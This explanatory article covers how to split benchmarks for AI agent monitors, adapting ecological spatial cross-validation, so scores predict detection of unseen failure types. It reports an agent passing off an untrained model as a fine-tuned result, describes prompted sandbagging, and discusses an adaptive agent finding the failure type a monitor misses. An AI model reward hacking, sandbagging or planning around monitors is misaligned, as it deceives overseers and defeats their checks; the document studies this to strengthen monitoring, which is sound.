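# Splitting safety benchmarks so that scores predict performance on new failure types

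## Monitors, test scores and related data

In AI safety, a monitor is a system that reads what an AI agent has done and scores how likely the agent is to have misbehaved. An agent here is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files and write code, often for long stretches with nobody watching. The monitor can be another language model with a written instruction, or a small classifier trained on labelled examples. Before relying on a monitor, its builders usually test it on a benchmark, a fixed collection of cases with known answers, and report a score.

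A monitor may score well on test cases that closely resemble the cases its builders worked from, yet miss kinds of misbehavior that nobody had recorded at the time. Ecologists and remote-sensing researchers, who map forests and species from field samples and satellite images, have argued about a similar problem for two decades. They have developed several ways of dividing data between building and testing, and some of these may work for monitors.

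### Monitors and their scores

AI companies already monitor the agents that do their internal work, as GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes. After an agent acts, a separate AI model reviews the record and flags whatever looks suspicious. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide how to respond. The monitor may be a chain of systems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a chain that starts with activation probes, which are small classifiers run on a model's internal numerical states. Next come a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, before people respond.

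A transcript is the record of one agent run. It contains the task, the agent's commands and messages, the output that came back, and sometimes the agent's written reasoning. In a benchmark, each transcript also has a label, misbehaving or benign. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, released a dataset of such transcripts called MALT. In one of them, an agent was asked to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. The agent skipped the training, made a link to the original model, and passed that off as the result. METR labels this generalized reward hacking, meaning an attempt to bypass or ignore a task's constraints. Reward hacking is a failure type, a named kind of agent misbehavior. Another is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A single run can have more than one of these labels.

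The items in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) are much shorter. Each item gives the monitor a task request and one solution to it. Every request appears twice, once with a misbehaving solution and once with a benign one. For a programming request, the two solutions might be programs that do the same job, one secure and one with a security hole.

Many monitors return a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a transcript counts as flagged. The detection rate is then the share of misbehaving cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign cases that it wrongly flags:

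detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Here TP (true positives) is the number of misbehaving cases the monitor flagged, and FN (false negatives) is the number it missed. FP (false positives) is the number of benign cases it flagged, and TN (true negatives) is the number it let pass. Yang and colleagues report the miss rate, which is one minus the detection rate, and call the false positive rate the "false alarm rate".

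For example, a monitor might give the four misbehaving transcripts in a benchmark scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five benign ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four misbehaving transcripts, a detection rate of 75%, and one of the five benign ones, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 eliminates the false positive, but the monitor then misses the misbehaving transcript that scored 0.6, and the detection rate falls to 50%.

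A third measure, the area under the curve (AUC), does not depend on a single threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUC is also the chance that the monitor scores a random misbehaving run above a random benign one. Four misbehaving and five benign runs make 20 pairs. The misbehaving runs at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all five benign runs, the one at 0.6 outscores four, and the one at 0.3 outscores three. The AUC is therefore 17 out of 20, or 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

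A high AUC doesn't guarantee a usable monitor. If a company has 10,000 benign runs a day and its monitor has a false positive rate of 5%, reviewers would get 500 false alarms every day. A monitor with a respectable AUC may catch little once the threshold is high enough to prevent that. METR reports both the AUC and the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate.

### Random splits and near-copies

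Builders need to compute whichever measure they prefer on cases they did not build from. *Cross-validation*, the testing guide for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, opens by warning that a model that had merely memorized the label of every case would score perfectly on those cases and be useless on any other. Builders therefore divide the data into a training set, which they build from, and a test set, which they hold back for scoring.

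A monitor that is just a language model and a prompt may involve no training in the strict sense, but its builders still reword the prompt, pick examples and set the threshold while looking at cases. The scikit-learn guide warns that repeatedly tweaking a model against a test set leaks knowledge of that set into the model, and the same presumably applies to rewording a prompt. Any case the builders consulted while making these choices belongs with the training set, even if its file is labelled as test data.

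A single split leaves part of the data unused for training, and the score depends on which cases happen to land in the test set. Cross-validation repeats the split with different test sets. In k-fold cross-validation, the builders divide the data into k parts, or folds, train on all but one, and test on the one left out. They repeat this until each fold has been left out once, then report the average score. With 500 transcripts and five folds, each round trains on 400 and tests on 100. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme version, in which each fold contains a single case.

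The simplest way to fill the folds is a random split, which assigns cases by chance and ignores how they are related. This does no harm if every case is an independent draw from the same source, but benchmark transcripts often aren't.

Suppose a team building a benchmark wants examples of sandbagging. They write one prompt template that tells the agent to fail its task while seeming to run short of time, fill in fifty different programming tasks, and keep the fifty transcripts. In every transcript, the agent writes that the clock has nearly run out just before it quits. A random five-fold split puts about forty transcripts in the training set and about ten in the test set. A monitor that has learned only to detect the phrase about the clock will catch all the test examples, and the team will record an excellent detection rate for sandbagging. But the monitor will miss an agent that sandbags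 by planting a small arithmetic error, because that agent never mentions the clock.

This happens even when the family of near-copies is small. With only five transcripts per template, each test transcript has four siblings. The chance that all four land in the same fold as the test transcript is roughly 0.2⁴, or about one in 600, so almost every test transcript will have at least one sibling in the training set.

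METR made part of MALT in a broadly similar way. Its staff designed system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before its task) to elicit several sandbagging behaviors, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for all of those runs. The model often mentioned in its reasoning that the user had told it to sabotage the task, so METR had a second model edit those mentions out. METR put all the other reasoning traces through the same procedure so that the editing itself wouldn't distinguish the prompted runs. This precaution is sensible, but it removes only the telltale phrases that somebody has noticed.

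A more general precaution is to keep related cases on the same side of the split. The scikit-learn guide gives the example of medical data with several samples from each patient. A flexible model can learn the peculiarities of individual patients, so testing how it performs on new patients requires keeping all of each patient's samples together. A group of related cases kept together in this way is called a block. Transcripts could be grouped by template, but two templates may themselves be related through a shared author, task, underlying model or failure type. Ecologists have long had to deal with data in which relatedness varies by degree.

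### Forest plots and distance

Spatial autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. *Spatial Autocorrelation* (Griffith, 2017) defines it as the correlation among observations that arises from their relative locations. For example, a field crew might measure the trees in a small forest plot and calculate the biomass, the weight of living material per hectare. Another plot a kilometre away has much the same soil and climate, so its biomass will probably be similar, and the first figure is a decent estimate of the second. It is a less reliable estimate for a plot 500 kilometres away.

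When a model that predicts biomass from satellite images and climate records is tested on randomly chosen plots, most test plots will be close to a training plot. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) argue in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* that an observation cannot independently check a model trained on its neighbours. Such a test plot is roughly like one more transcript from a template that already produced fifty training transcripts.

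The model can exploit this without the coordinates of the plots. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary lizard that spread gradually through an archipelago from a single source. Neighbouring islands have similar populations because of that history, and they also have similar climates. A model that predicts lizards from climate will therefore appear to work even if climate has no effect on the lizard, because climate stands in for location. A stock phrase in a transcript could stand in for the template in the same way.

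To find out how far the resemblance between places reaches, researchers draw a variogram. They take every pair of plots, note the distance between the two, and square the difference in biomass. They then sort the pairs by distance, average the squared differences within each distance class, and halve the result:

γ(h) = (1 / 2N(h)) × Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)²

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the biomass values of a pair of plots, the sum runs over all pairs about a distance h apart, and N(h) is the number of such pairs. Strictly, this is the semivariogram, but many authors use the two words interchangeably. The curve usually starts low, climbs with distance and levels off. The distance at which it levels off is the autocorrelation range, beyond which two plots are no more alike than any two chosen at random. Some curves only approach their plateau gradually, and the range is then conventionally taken as the distance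 at which the curve reaches 95% of the plateau's height.

A correlogram presents the same information, but its vertical axis is the correlation between plots, which is high at short distances and falls to about zero at the range. Suppose plots a kilometre apart typically differ by 20 tonnes per hectare and distant plots by 100. The variogram is then 200 at one kilometre and 5,000 on the plateau, so the correlation at one kilometre is 1 − 200/5,000, or 0.96.

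Roberts and colleagues treat time, group membership and evolutionary descent as sources of dependence besides spatial distance: this year's antelope population resembles last year's, hyenas in one clan move together, and species that diverged recently tend to share traits. Descent is perhaps the best analogy for transcripts, which have no physical location. Two transcripts from one template are like siblings, and two from different templates for the same failure type are something like cousins. Nobody appears to have applied the spatial methods directly to a benchmark of agent monitors, so each extension from forests to transcripts is an inference that needs its own argument.

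### Blocks and buffers

Blocked cross-validation holds out each block of data in turn. *Assessing the Performance of Spatial Cross-Validation Approaches* (Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest spatial form, in which the researcher lays a regular grid over the study area and treats all the observations in each cell as one block. Other versions use an algorithm to group the observations into clusters.

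The difference is clear with 100 plots in a straight line, one kilometre apart, and an autocorrelation range of five kilometres. Under a random five-fold split, a test plot in the middle of the line has an adjacent training plot about 96% of the time. If the researcher instead divides the line into ten blocks of ten plots and holds out plots 41 to 50, plot 45 is five kilometres from the nearest training plot, but plot 41 is still next to plot 40. Mahoney and colleagues point out this weakness at the edges of blocks. The usual remedy is a buffer, a strip around the held-out block that the researcher also excludes from training.

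In buffered leave-one-out, the researcher tests on one plot at a time, after removing every plot within a set distance of it from the training set. According to the documentation for blockCV, an R package that creates such splits, this distance should ideally equal the range of spatial autocorrelation. To test plot 45 with a five-kilometre buffer, the researcher drops plots 40 to 44 and 46 to 50 and trains on the remaining 89. This gives every test plot the same minimum separation from the training data, but requires fitting a hundred models instead of the ten needed with blocks.

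Both methods adapt fairly naturally to monitors. Leave-one-type-out is blocked cross-validation in which each block is one failure type. For example, the builders train the monitor on everything except sandbagging, then test it on sandbagging. Leave-one-dataset-out uses each source dataset as a block. To add a buffer, the builders would delete any training transcript too similar to the test transcript, which requires a measure of similarity between transcripts.

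### Interpolation and extrapolation

Blocking can also make a test harder than the model's actual task. A model interpolates when it predicts for cases like those in its training data, and extrapolates when it predicts for cases unlike any of them. If one block contains the only mountain in the region, holding out that block forces the model to predict biomass at altitudes absent from its training data. Its error there may be a poor guide to its error when it interpolates between two lowland plots. Ecography's *Structure in your data can undermine your model validations* (2017) lists forced extrapolation among the problems that blocking can introduce. Roberts and colleagues base the choice of split on what the model is for. A random split may be a fair test if the model will only predict for the places or individuals that supplied its training data, but a model that must predict for new ones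 should be tested with blocks.

The standard in either case is deployment risk, the average error over the cases a system will meet in use. Optimism is the amount by which a test score overstates performance in use. A random split tends to produce optimism when near-copies appear in both the training and test sets. A blocked split can instead understate performance if the blocks differ more from one another than future cases will differ from the training data.

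A working monitor will presumably meet both familiar failures, such as agents sandbagging in ways that resemble the old transcripts, and occasional failures for which no label exists. The unfamiliar ones are harder to prepare for, because builders cannot collect examples of a failure that nobody has thought of. They can only leave a known failure type out of the monitor's development and check whether the monitor catches it anyway. Holding out a whole failure type in this way is closer to a test of extrapolation, while holding out one template and training on others for the same failure type is closer to a test of interpolation. Which way of splitting a benchmark gives a score that holds for failure types the monitor's builders have not seen?

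## What a split score estimates

A score from a split benchmark is an average over test cases, so its meaning depends on which cases the split puts in the test set. A random split and a leave-one-type-out split may give the same monitor very different scores that are both accurate, because the first measures how well it detects failure types it was trained on and the second how well it detects a type left out of training.

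### Deployment risk

Brenning and Suesse (2026) set out the theory for maps of quantities such as air pollution in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*. They write each prediction a model has to make as a prediction task T = (x, d), where x is the set of predictors at a location, such as elevation and population density, and d is the difficulty, which they usually measure as the distance to the nearest training observation.

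In this notation, the deployment risk of a model f is:

R_deploy(f) = E[L(T, f)], with T drawn from P_target

Here E is the expected value (the long-run average), L is the loss (a number for how bad a prediction was), and P_target is the distribution of tasks in use. For a monitor that reads transcripts of misbehavior, the loss could be 1 for each transcript it misses and 0 for each it catches. The deployment risk is then the monitor's miss rate in use.

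Cross-validation averages the losses on the held-out cases instead:

cross-validated risk = (1/n) × (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ)

This average estimates the expected loss under P_CV, the distribution of tasks that the folds generate. If the cases are independent draws from the target distribution, P_CV equals P_target and the score is approximately unbiased. The two often differ, as in the German air-pollution data that Brenning and Suesse analyse, where half of the 503 monitoring stations are in the most densely populated 2% of the country. A plain average over stations mostly describes city air, even though most of the map is countryside.

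Choosing a different split changes P_CV but not P_target. Suppose, as an invented example, that a monitor misses 5% of the misbehaving transcripts whose prompt template appears in its training data and 50% of those from new templates. Under a random split, 90% of the test transcripts come from familiar templates, so the reported miss rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.50, or 9.5%. Blocking by template puts only new templates in the test set, so the reported rate is 50%. If 40% of the misbehavior in deployment follows familiar templates, the true miss rate is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.50, or 32%, which the random split underestimates and blocking overestimates.

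Roberts and colleagues advise matching the split to the model's purpose, and Yuval and Rosset (2025) formalize this idea in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*. They prove that cross-validation is unbiased for any loss function if the held-out case relates to its training data in the same way that the future case will relate to its own. They consider repeated observations of the same entities on different days. A future observation of a known entity shares the entity with the training data but not the day, while an observation of a new entity shares neither. Similarly, for monitors, a transcript from a new sandbagging template shares its failure type with the training data, while a transcript of an unrecorded type shares neither template nor type.

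Yuval and Rosset also derive the size of the bias for a wide class of losses. For a monitor that either flags a transcript or lets it pass, their expression reduces to:

error rate in use − cross-validated error rate = 2 × (C_CV − C_use)

C is the covariance between the monitor's flag (1 if flagged, 0 if not) and the true label (1 if misbehaving, 0 if benign). C_CV is its value in the test folds, and C_use is its value in deployment. Suppose half of all transcripts show misbehavior, and in the test folds the monitor flags 90% of those and 10% of the benign ones. Then C_CV is 0.45 − 0.25, or 0.20. If the monitor flags 70% and 30% in deployment, C_use is 0.35 − 0.25, or 0.10. Twice the difference is 0.20, which equals the increase in error rate from 10% to 30%. Near-copies of test transcripts in the training set inflate C_CV but not C_use.

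Builders can keep their random split if they add an estimate of this gap to the cross-validated error. But the derivation requires future cases to have the same distribution of features as the recorded ones. New templates for sandbagging may nearly meet this condition, but an unrecorded failure type probably won't, because the agent's commands and messages would be different.

### Reweighting and coverage

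When a split generates the right tasks in the wrong proportions, builders can reweight them. To see how, write the deployment risk as a sum over tasks, then multiply and divide each term by p_CV(T), the probability that the split generates that task:

R_deploy = Σ p_target(T) × L(T) = Σ p_CV(T) × w(T) × L(T)

w(T) = p_target(T) / p_CV(T)

The ratio w(T) is the importance weight. In the invented example, transcripts from familiar templates make up 40% of misbehavior in use and 90% of the random test set, so each gets a weight of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Those from new templates get 0.6/0.1, or 6. The weighted miss rate is 0.9 × 0.44 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 6 × 0.50, which gives the correct 32%. Weighting makes the score noisier because almost all of the estimate comes from a tenth of the test transcripts. Brenning and Suesse add that direct estimates of the ratio are often unstable when tasks have many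 descriptors, and their target-weighted estimator matches only a few summaries of the target.

The algebra fails if p_CV(T) is zero for a task that occurs in use, because the ratio is then undefined. The coverage condition is therefore that every task that occurs in use must have some chance of appearing in validation. An unrecorded failure type violates this condition by definition, since the builders have no transcript of it to weight more heavily.

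Separating recorded from unrecorded types makes the damage easier to see:

R_deploy = (1 − u) × R_known + u × R_new

Here u is the share of misbehaving transcripts in use that belong to unrecorded types, and R_known and R_new are the miss rates on recorded and unrecorded types. Reweighting can improve the estimate of R_known but gives no information about R_new. If R_known is 10% and u is 20%, the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 8% to 28%, depending on R_new. The builders also cannot determine u from the benchmark.

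Leave-one-type-out seems to offer a partial way around this. When the builders hold out sandbagging, the held-out tasks match tasks of a truly new type on d, because both types are absent from the training set. They don't match on x, because their content is still sandbagging. The coverage condition therefore holds only if the builders describe tasks solely by whether their type is absent from training. Whether such a coarse description is good enough depends on how similar the monitor's losses on held-out types are to its losses on new ones.

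### The assumption of exchangeable types

Leave-one-type-out therefore assumes that new failure types relate to the recorded types as the recorded types relate to one another. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) states the equivalent assumption for image classifiers that must work in new domains. Researchers who choose a classifier by holding out one domain at a time assume that training and test domains come from a single meta-distribution, which is a distribution over domains instead of single images. For a monitor, one would first draw a failure type and then transcripts of that type.

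One of their datasets shows how the assumption can fail. It contains handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees, with each angle treated as a domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one of the four middle angles, an ordinary classifier got about 99% of the digits right. When they held out an angle at either end of the range, it got 95.6% and 96.7%. The 98% average across all six angles is a reasonable forecast for digits at 20 degrees, but probably too high for 90 degrees, which is beyond every angle in the training data.

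A weaker requirement than a common meta-distribution is exchangeability. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, explain it with a study that recruits classrooms and then several children from each. The researchers want to predict the test score of a child from a classroom outside the study. Hierarchical exchangeability requires that reordering the classrooms, the new one included, leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged, and that the same holds for reordering the children within a classroom:

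(Z₁, …, Z_K, Z_K+1) has the same distribution as any reordering of the groups

Each Z is all the data from one group, and group K+1 is the new one. When the groups are failure types instead of classrooms, the requirement is roughly that an expert given thirteen unlabelled types, twelve recorded and one new, could do no better than chance at picking out the new one.

If that holds, the new type has a 1 in 13 chance of being the hardest of the thirteen for a given monitor, ties aside. The builders could then say, without knowing anything else about the new type, that the monitor will probably do no worse on it than on its worst recorded type. The 1 in 13 figure assumes that the builders made the monitor without using any of the twelve recorded types. It is only approximate for leave-one-type-out, which tests each type on a slightly different monitor, trained on the other eleven, while the deployed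 monitor has trained on all twelve.

A builder can assume that failure types are exchangeable even though nobody samples them at random. Medical statisticians face the same issue when they combine clinical trials. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) note that trials are not a random sample, since researchers design each one in the light of earlier results. They treat exchangeability as a judgement that the effects may differ but nobody can tell in advance which will be larger. If a known characteristic does predict the size of the effect, they recommend partial exchangeability, which means treating the effects as exchangeable only after adjusting for that characteristic. In monitoring, such a characteristic might be whether the agent's written reasoning admits to the misbehavior. A builder might then treat all silent failures as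 exchangeable with one another but not with the confessed ones.

Whether the judgement is reasonable depends on how failure types enter the record. It is probably most reasonable when a company's reviewers read a random sample of its agents' transcripts, name each new type of failure they find, and do the same next year with similar agents doing similar work. Next year's types would then come from much the same process as this year's.

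A record built from whatever people happened to notice is less trustworthy. Conspicuous failures enter it early, so the types still missing may be the ones that are hard to spot, and a monitor is likely to find them hard to spot too. The number of transcripts per type can also reflect how easy a type is to spot. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the size of a group is unrelated to what the group is like, but a failure type may have thousands of transcripts because it was easy to elicit and label. A new, more capable model might also misbehave in ways that earlier models could not, just as the digits at 90 degrees lie outside the old range.

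The assumption fails most plainly for an agent that adapts to the monitor. The agent might learn during training which actions bring a penalty, or it might read about the monitor and plan around it. The target distribution then depends on the monitor, so P_target in the formula for deployment risk becomes P_target(f). Brenning and Suesse require that the user can specify the target distribution, and they warn that this is hard when the conditions generating the data evolve. Their examples are changing environments and time series, so applying the warning to an adaptive agent is an inference, but the difficulty is surely worse with an opponent. Suppose a monitor's detection rates on twelve held-out types average 72% and the lowest is 30%. An agent that misbehaves without regard to the monitor may face a detection rate near the average. An agent that can find the type the monitor detects least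 often will face a rate of 30% at most, and the rate could be lower still for a type it invents to evade the monitor.

### Why twelve types are few

Even if the types are exchangeable, a benchmark may contain too few of them. *New Report* (2026), on the statistics of AI evaluation, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The uncertainty about generalized accuracy is larger because it includes chance variation in which questions the benchmark contains. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Failure types add more chance variation, since a benchmark also contains only some of the possible types.

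Consider an illustration with 3,000 misbehaving transcripts in 12 types of 250 each. Transcripts of the same type tend to be caught or missed together, so each additional one adds less information than an independent case would. Medical trials that recruit whole clinics meet the same problem. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

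D = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of cases per cluster and r is the intracluster correlation, the share of total variance that lies between clusters. The formula assumes clusters of equal size. With m = 250 and an assumed r of 0.2, D is 1 + 249 × 0.2, or 50.8. The effective sample size is 3,000 / 50.8, or about 59, so the 3,000 transcripts estimate the average detection rate over possible types about as precisely as 59 independent transcripts would.

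Adding transcripts of the same types would hardly help. Doubling the benchmark to 500 per type raises the effective sample size from 59.1 to 59.5, and no number of transcripts could raise it above 12/0.2, or 60. Cutting the benchmark to 25 per type, a tenth of its original size, still leaves about 52. Spreading the original 3,000 transcripts over 24 types would give about 116. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that, in the extreme case, the subjects within a cluster are identical and measuring a second one gains nothing. The effective sample size then equals the number of clusters.

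A builder wants to know more than the average. Higgins and colleagues compare two collections of medical studies, one of eight real trials with similar results and one of 80 invented studies with widely varying results. Both give the same average effect with the same standard error, but a doctor would draw very different conclusions from them because, in the invented collection, the effect in the next hospital could be almost anything.

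For a second illustration, suppose detection rates across the 12 types average 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.20. (At that average, a standard deviation of 0.20 corresponds to an intracluster correlation of almost exactly 0.2, so this could be the same benchmark.) The standard error of the mean is 0.20/√12, or 0.058, and a 95% confidence interval for the mean is about ±0.13. For one new type, the uncertainty about the mean has to be combined with the spread of the types around it. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, give the usual formula for performance in a new setting:

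mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation between settings, SE is the standard error of the mean, and t comes from Student's t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom for k settings. With k = 12, t is 2.23, and the interval is ±2.23 × √(0.20² + 0.058²), or about ±0.46. The builders therefore know very little about performance on the next failure type, even though they know the average fairly well.

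Adding types narrows the interval for the average much more than the interval for a new type. With 100 types and the same spread, the standard error falls to 0.02, but the interval for a new type is still about ±0.40. Most of that width comes from real differences between types, which more data won't remove. The builders could narrow the new-type interval only by making the monitor perform more uniformly across types or by finding a characteristic that predicts which types it will miss.

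An interval of 0.72 ± 0.46 runs from 0.26 to 1.18, but a detection rate cannot exceed 1. The usual remedy is to work on the logit scale, where a rate p becomes log(p/(1 − p)) and has no upper or lower limit. In the example, the mean becomes 0.94 and the standard deviation roughly 1. Computing the interval on that scale and converting back gives about 0.20 to 0.96. The AUC has the same problem. Snell and colleagues found in simulations that its distribution across settings was often skewed and that the logit scale usually brought it closer to normal. They applied both scales to QRISK2, a model that predicts heart disease and stroke, using data from 25 medical practices. The 95% interval for the AUC in a new practice was 0.69 to 0.97 on the original scale and 0.67 to 0.92 on the logit scale.

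The logit scale is not always the better choice. *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* derives an interval for the AUC in a new cluster by assuming that AUCs are normally distributed across clusters, and Snell and colleagues report that the original scale suited that paper's example better. The logit is also infinite for any failure type that the monitor catches every time. A statistical model fitted to the counts of caught and missed transcripts, with a separate effect for each failure type, avoids this problem. NIST recommends considering models of this general kind for AI benchmarks, though its examples concern differences between questions.

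With so few types, even the width of the interval is uncertain. If the true rates follow a normal distribution, an observed standard deviation of 0.20 across 12 types is compatible with a true value from about 0.14 to 0.34. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated thousands of meta-analyses to test such intervals. In one scenario with five very different studies, the method that best maintained its nominal 95% coverage did so only on average. About 60% of its intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects, and a few covered only 20–60%. A builder with a single benchmark has only one interval and cannot tell how far its coverage is from 95%.

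It is possible to drop the normal distribution altogether, but doing so requires more types. Lee and colleagues devised hierarchical conformal prediction, which relies only on exchangeability. They don't discuss monitors, but their method could be adapted to set a threshold low enough that a monitor flags a misbehaving transcript of a new type with 95% probability. The monitor's builders would score transcripts from K types that they had not used to make it. They would give each type a weight of 1/(K + 1) and reserve the last 1/(K + 1) for the new type, assuming pessimistically that its transcripts score below every threshold. They would then choose the highest threshold with at least 95% of the weight at or above it.

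With 12 types, the recorded transcripts carry only 12/13 of the weight, or 92.3%, so only a threshold that flags everything can guarantee 95%. Mallick and colleagues note that the method is conservative when there are few groups. A useful 95% guarantee needs at least 19 types, because 19/20 is 95%, and these can't include the types used to build the monitor. Even with 19, the threshold would be the lowest score of any misbehaving transcript in the set, and the false positive rate might be intolerable. The guarantee is also an average over possible new types, so the monitor could meet it and still miss some types entirely.

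### What could stand for distance

The discussion so far treats a failure type as a block with clear edges. Ecologists can measure the distance between sites, so they can make blocks larger, add buffers and see how errors grow as the test sites get farther from the training data. There is no agreed measure of distance between two agent failures, but one of several candidates is embedding distance. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. The pairings in this table are inferences.

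| Candidate | Nearest counterpart in ecology | What a held-out block would test |
|---|---|---|
| Place in a taxonomy of failures | Evolutionary descent | An unfamiliar kind of misbehavior |
| Environment (the agent's task and tools) | Study site | A new workplace |
| Generating model | Species or individual | An agent that runs on a different model |
| Prompt template | Family or clan | A new wording of a known failure |
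| Source dataset | Survey by one field team | Another team's collecting and labelling habits |
| Date | Time | Later transcripts |
| Embedding distance | Difference in measured conditions, such as climate | Text unlike the training text |

The taxonomy is the most direct basis for splitting when a monitor has to catch new kinds of misbehavior, but it is also the most arbitrary. Which failure types count as related depends on how somebody drew up the list, whereas species are related by common descent, whatever biologists call them. Suppose six of the twelve types are ways of gaming a test. Holding out one of them leaves five close relatives in the training set, so the monitor may do well. If the builders merge the six into one type, holding it out removes them all, and the detection rate may fall sharply even though the monitor and the transcripts are the same. Anyone reporting a leave-one-type-out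 score should therefore say how coarse the types are.

Benchmark builders do not choose the boundaries between source datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for prompt attacks (inputs that try to make a language model disobey its instructions), trains on all datasets but one and tests on the one left out. It compares this with leaving out whole categories of attack, and describes splitting by dataset as finer-grained. But a new dataset may contain only familiar failures in an unfamiliar format, so leaving one out does not necessarily test the classifier on new failure types. If the score drops, the cause could be the format, the templates, the model that generated the examples or the labelling rules, because all of these can change from one dataset to another.

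Statisticians working with spatiotemporal data can separate such influences by holding out a location and a period together. *A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics* (Otto, Fassò and Maranzano, 2024) describes leave-location-out, leave-time-out, and a combination in which the training set contains neither the test location nor the test period. A benchmark with twelve failure types and four generating models could use the same scheme. To test sandbagging by one model, the builders would exclude all sandbagging transcripts and all transcripts from that model from the training set, which would leave 69% of the transcripts if they are evenly spread across types and models. This requires every failure type to occur with several models. METR's prompted sandbagging runs all came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so those runs cannot separate the effect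 of the failure type from that of the model.

Dates put failure types on a real scale with a direction, so builders can train on types recorded before a certain date and test on types that first appeared after it. This resembles the monitor's actual situation more closely than holding out types in arbitrary order, and it amounts to what Otto and colleagues call last-block or forward validation. They caution that cross-validation can be badly misleading when a series changes character over time, because the future may differ from the training period, the test period or both. A split by date would also leave few types in the test set, so the intervals around the scores would be wide.

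Embedding distance is the natural choice for a buffer because it is the only candidate that gives every pair of transcripts a graded value. Otto and colleagues note that even in spatial statistics, distance can be measured along a network instead of in a straight line. But an embedding may mostly reflect the subject of the task. Paired programs like those in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues would have nearly the same embedding if they differed only by a security hole. Transcripts of two agents cheating in the same way, one on a spreadsheet and the other on a web server, might be far apart.

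Builders can check whether a proposed distance is useful. Otto and colleagues describe error profiles, which plot a model's error against the distance from the test cases to the training data. For a monitor, the plot would show its miss rate against the embedding distance to the nearest misbehaving training transcript. If the miss rate climbs with distance and then levels off, the distance is probably capturing something relevant, and the point where the curve flattens would suggest a size for the buffer. If the curve is flat, a buffer based on that distance would discard training data without benefit. The plot would cover only recorded failures, though, and the relationship might not hold for others.

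A forester has a map as well as the plots' coordinates. Satellite images cover every hectare of the region, including those without a plot, so the forester can list the tasks that make up P_target and see which conditions the plots leave out. Otto and colleagues describe a method that marks an "area of applicability" on such a map, excluding places whose conditions are too far from anything in the training data. Unlabelled transcripts from a company's own agents could partly substitute for the map by showing which tasks and tools are common in use but missing from the benchmark. The monitor's users could also send the strangest transcripts to a human reviewer. But a new failure may look like ordinary work, and its transcript would then lie close to thousands of benign ones, well inside any area of applicability. Transcripts also can't show failures that agents haven't yet committed, and agents,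 unlike forests, can change after they are measured.

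## Field data scored under random and blocked splits

Researchers can measure how much a split matters by using the same real dataset and kind of model each time and changing only how they divide the data. Ecologists and remote-sensing researchers have done this many times. In some studies the random and blocked scores hardly differ, and in others the model's apparent skill almost disappears under blocking.

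### Forest biomass in central Africa

Two widely used maps of the carbon in tropical forests had good validation scores, yet they showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa. Ploton and colleagues suspected the validation was at fault. They reproduced the usual mapping method with field inventories of 11.8 million trees from 113 logging concessions in five countries. They combined the plots into about 60,000 one-kilometre pixels and kept the 28,225 that had dense forest cover, at least three plots and almost no clearing or fire during the study period.

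Their model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the data. Its inputs were nine satellite measurements of how the vegetation reflects light and 27 environmental variables, such as rainfall, temperature and slope. They scored it with R², here the squared correlation between predicted and observed biomass. An R² of 1 means a perfect linear relationship between the two, and 0 means none.

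Under random 10-fold cross-validation, R² was 0.53 and the typical error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare, or 19% of the average biomass. The team then grouped the pixels into 44 geographic clusters, each at most 150 kilometres across, and held out one cluster at a time. They chose that size because the autocorrelation range of biomass was about 120 kilometres. R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes. Always predicting the average biomass of the training pixels would have given an error of 82 tonnes, so all 36 variables reduced the error by only about 5%.

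Even the R² of 0.14 probably overstated accuracy in remote forest, because some pixels in a held-out cluster were still close to training pixels in the next one. The team therefore also used buffered leave-one-out. They tested 100 randomly chosen pixels with 16 buffer radii from 0 to 150 kilometres, fitting a new model each time, and repeated this ten times, for 16,000 fits. With no buffer, R² averaged 0.50, close to the random 10-fold result. It dropped to about 0.15 when the nearest training pixel was 50 kilometres away and was practically zero beyond 100 kilometres.

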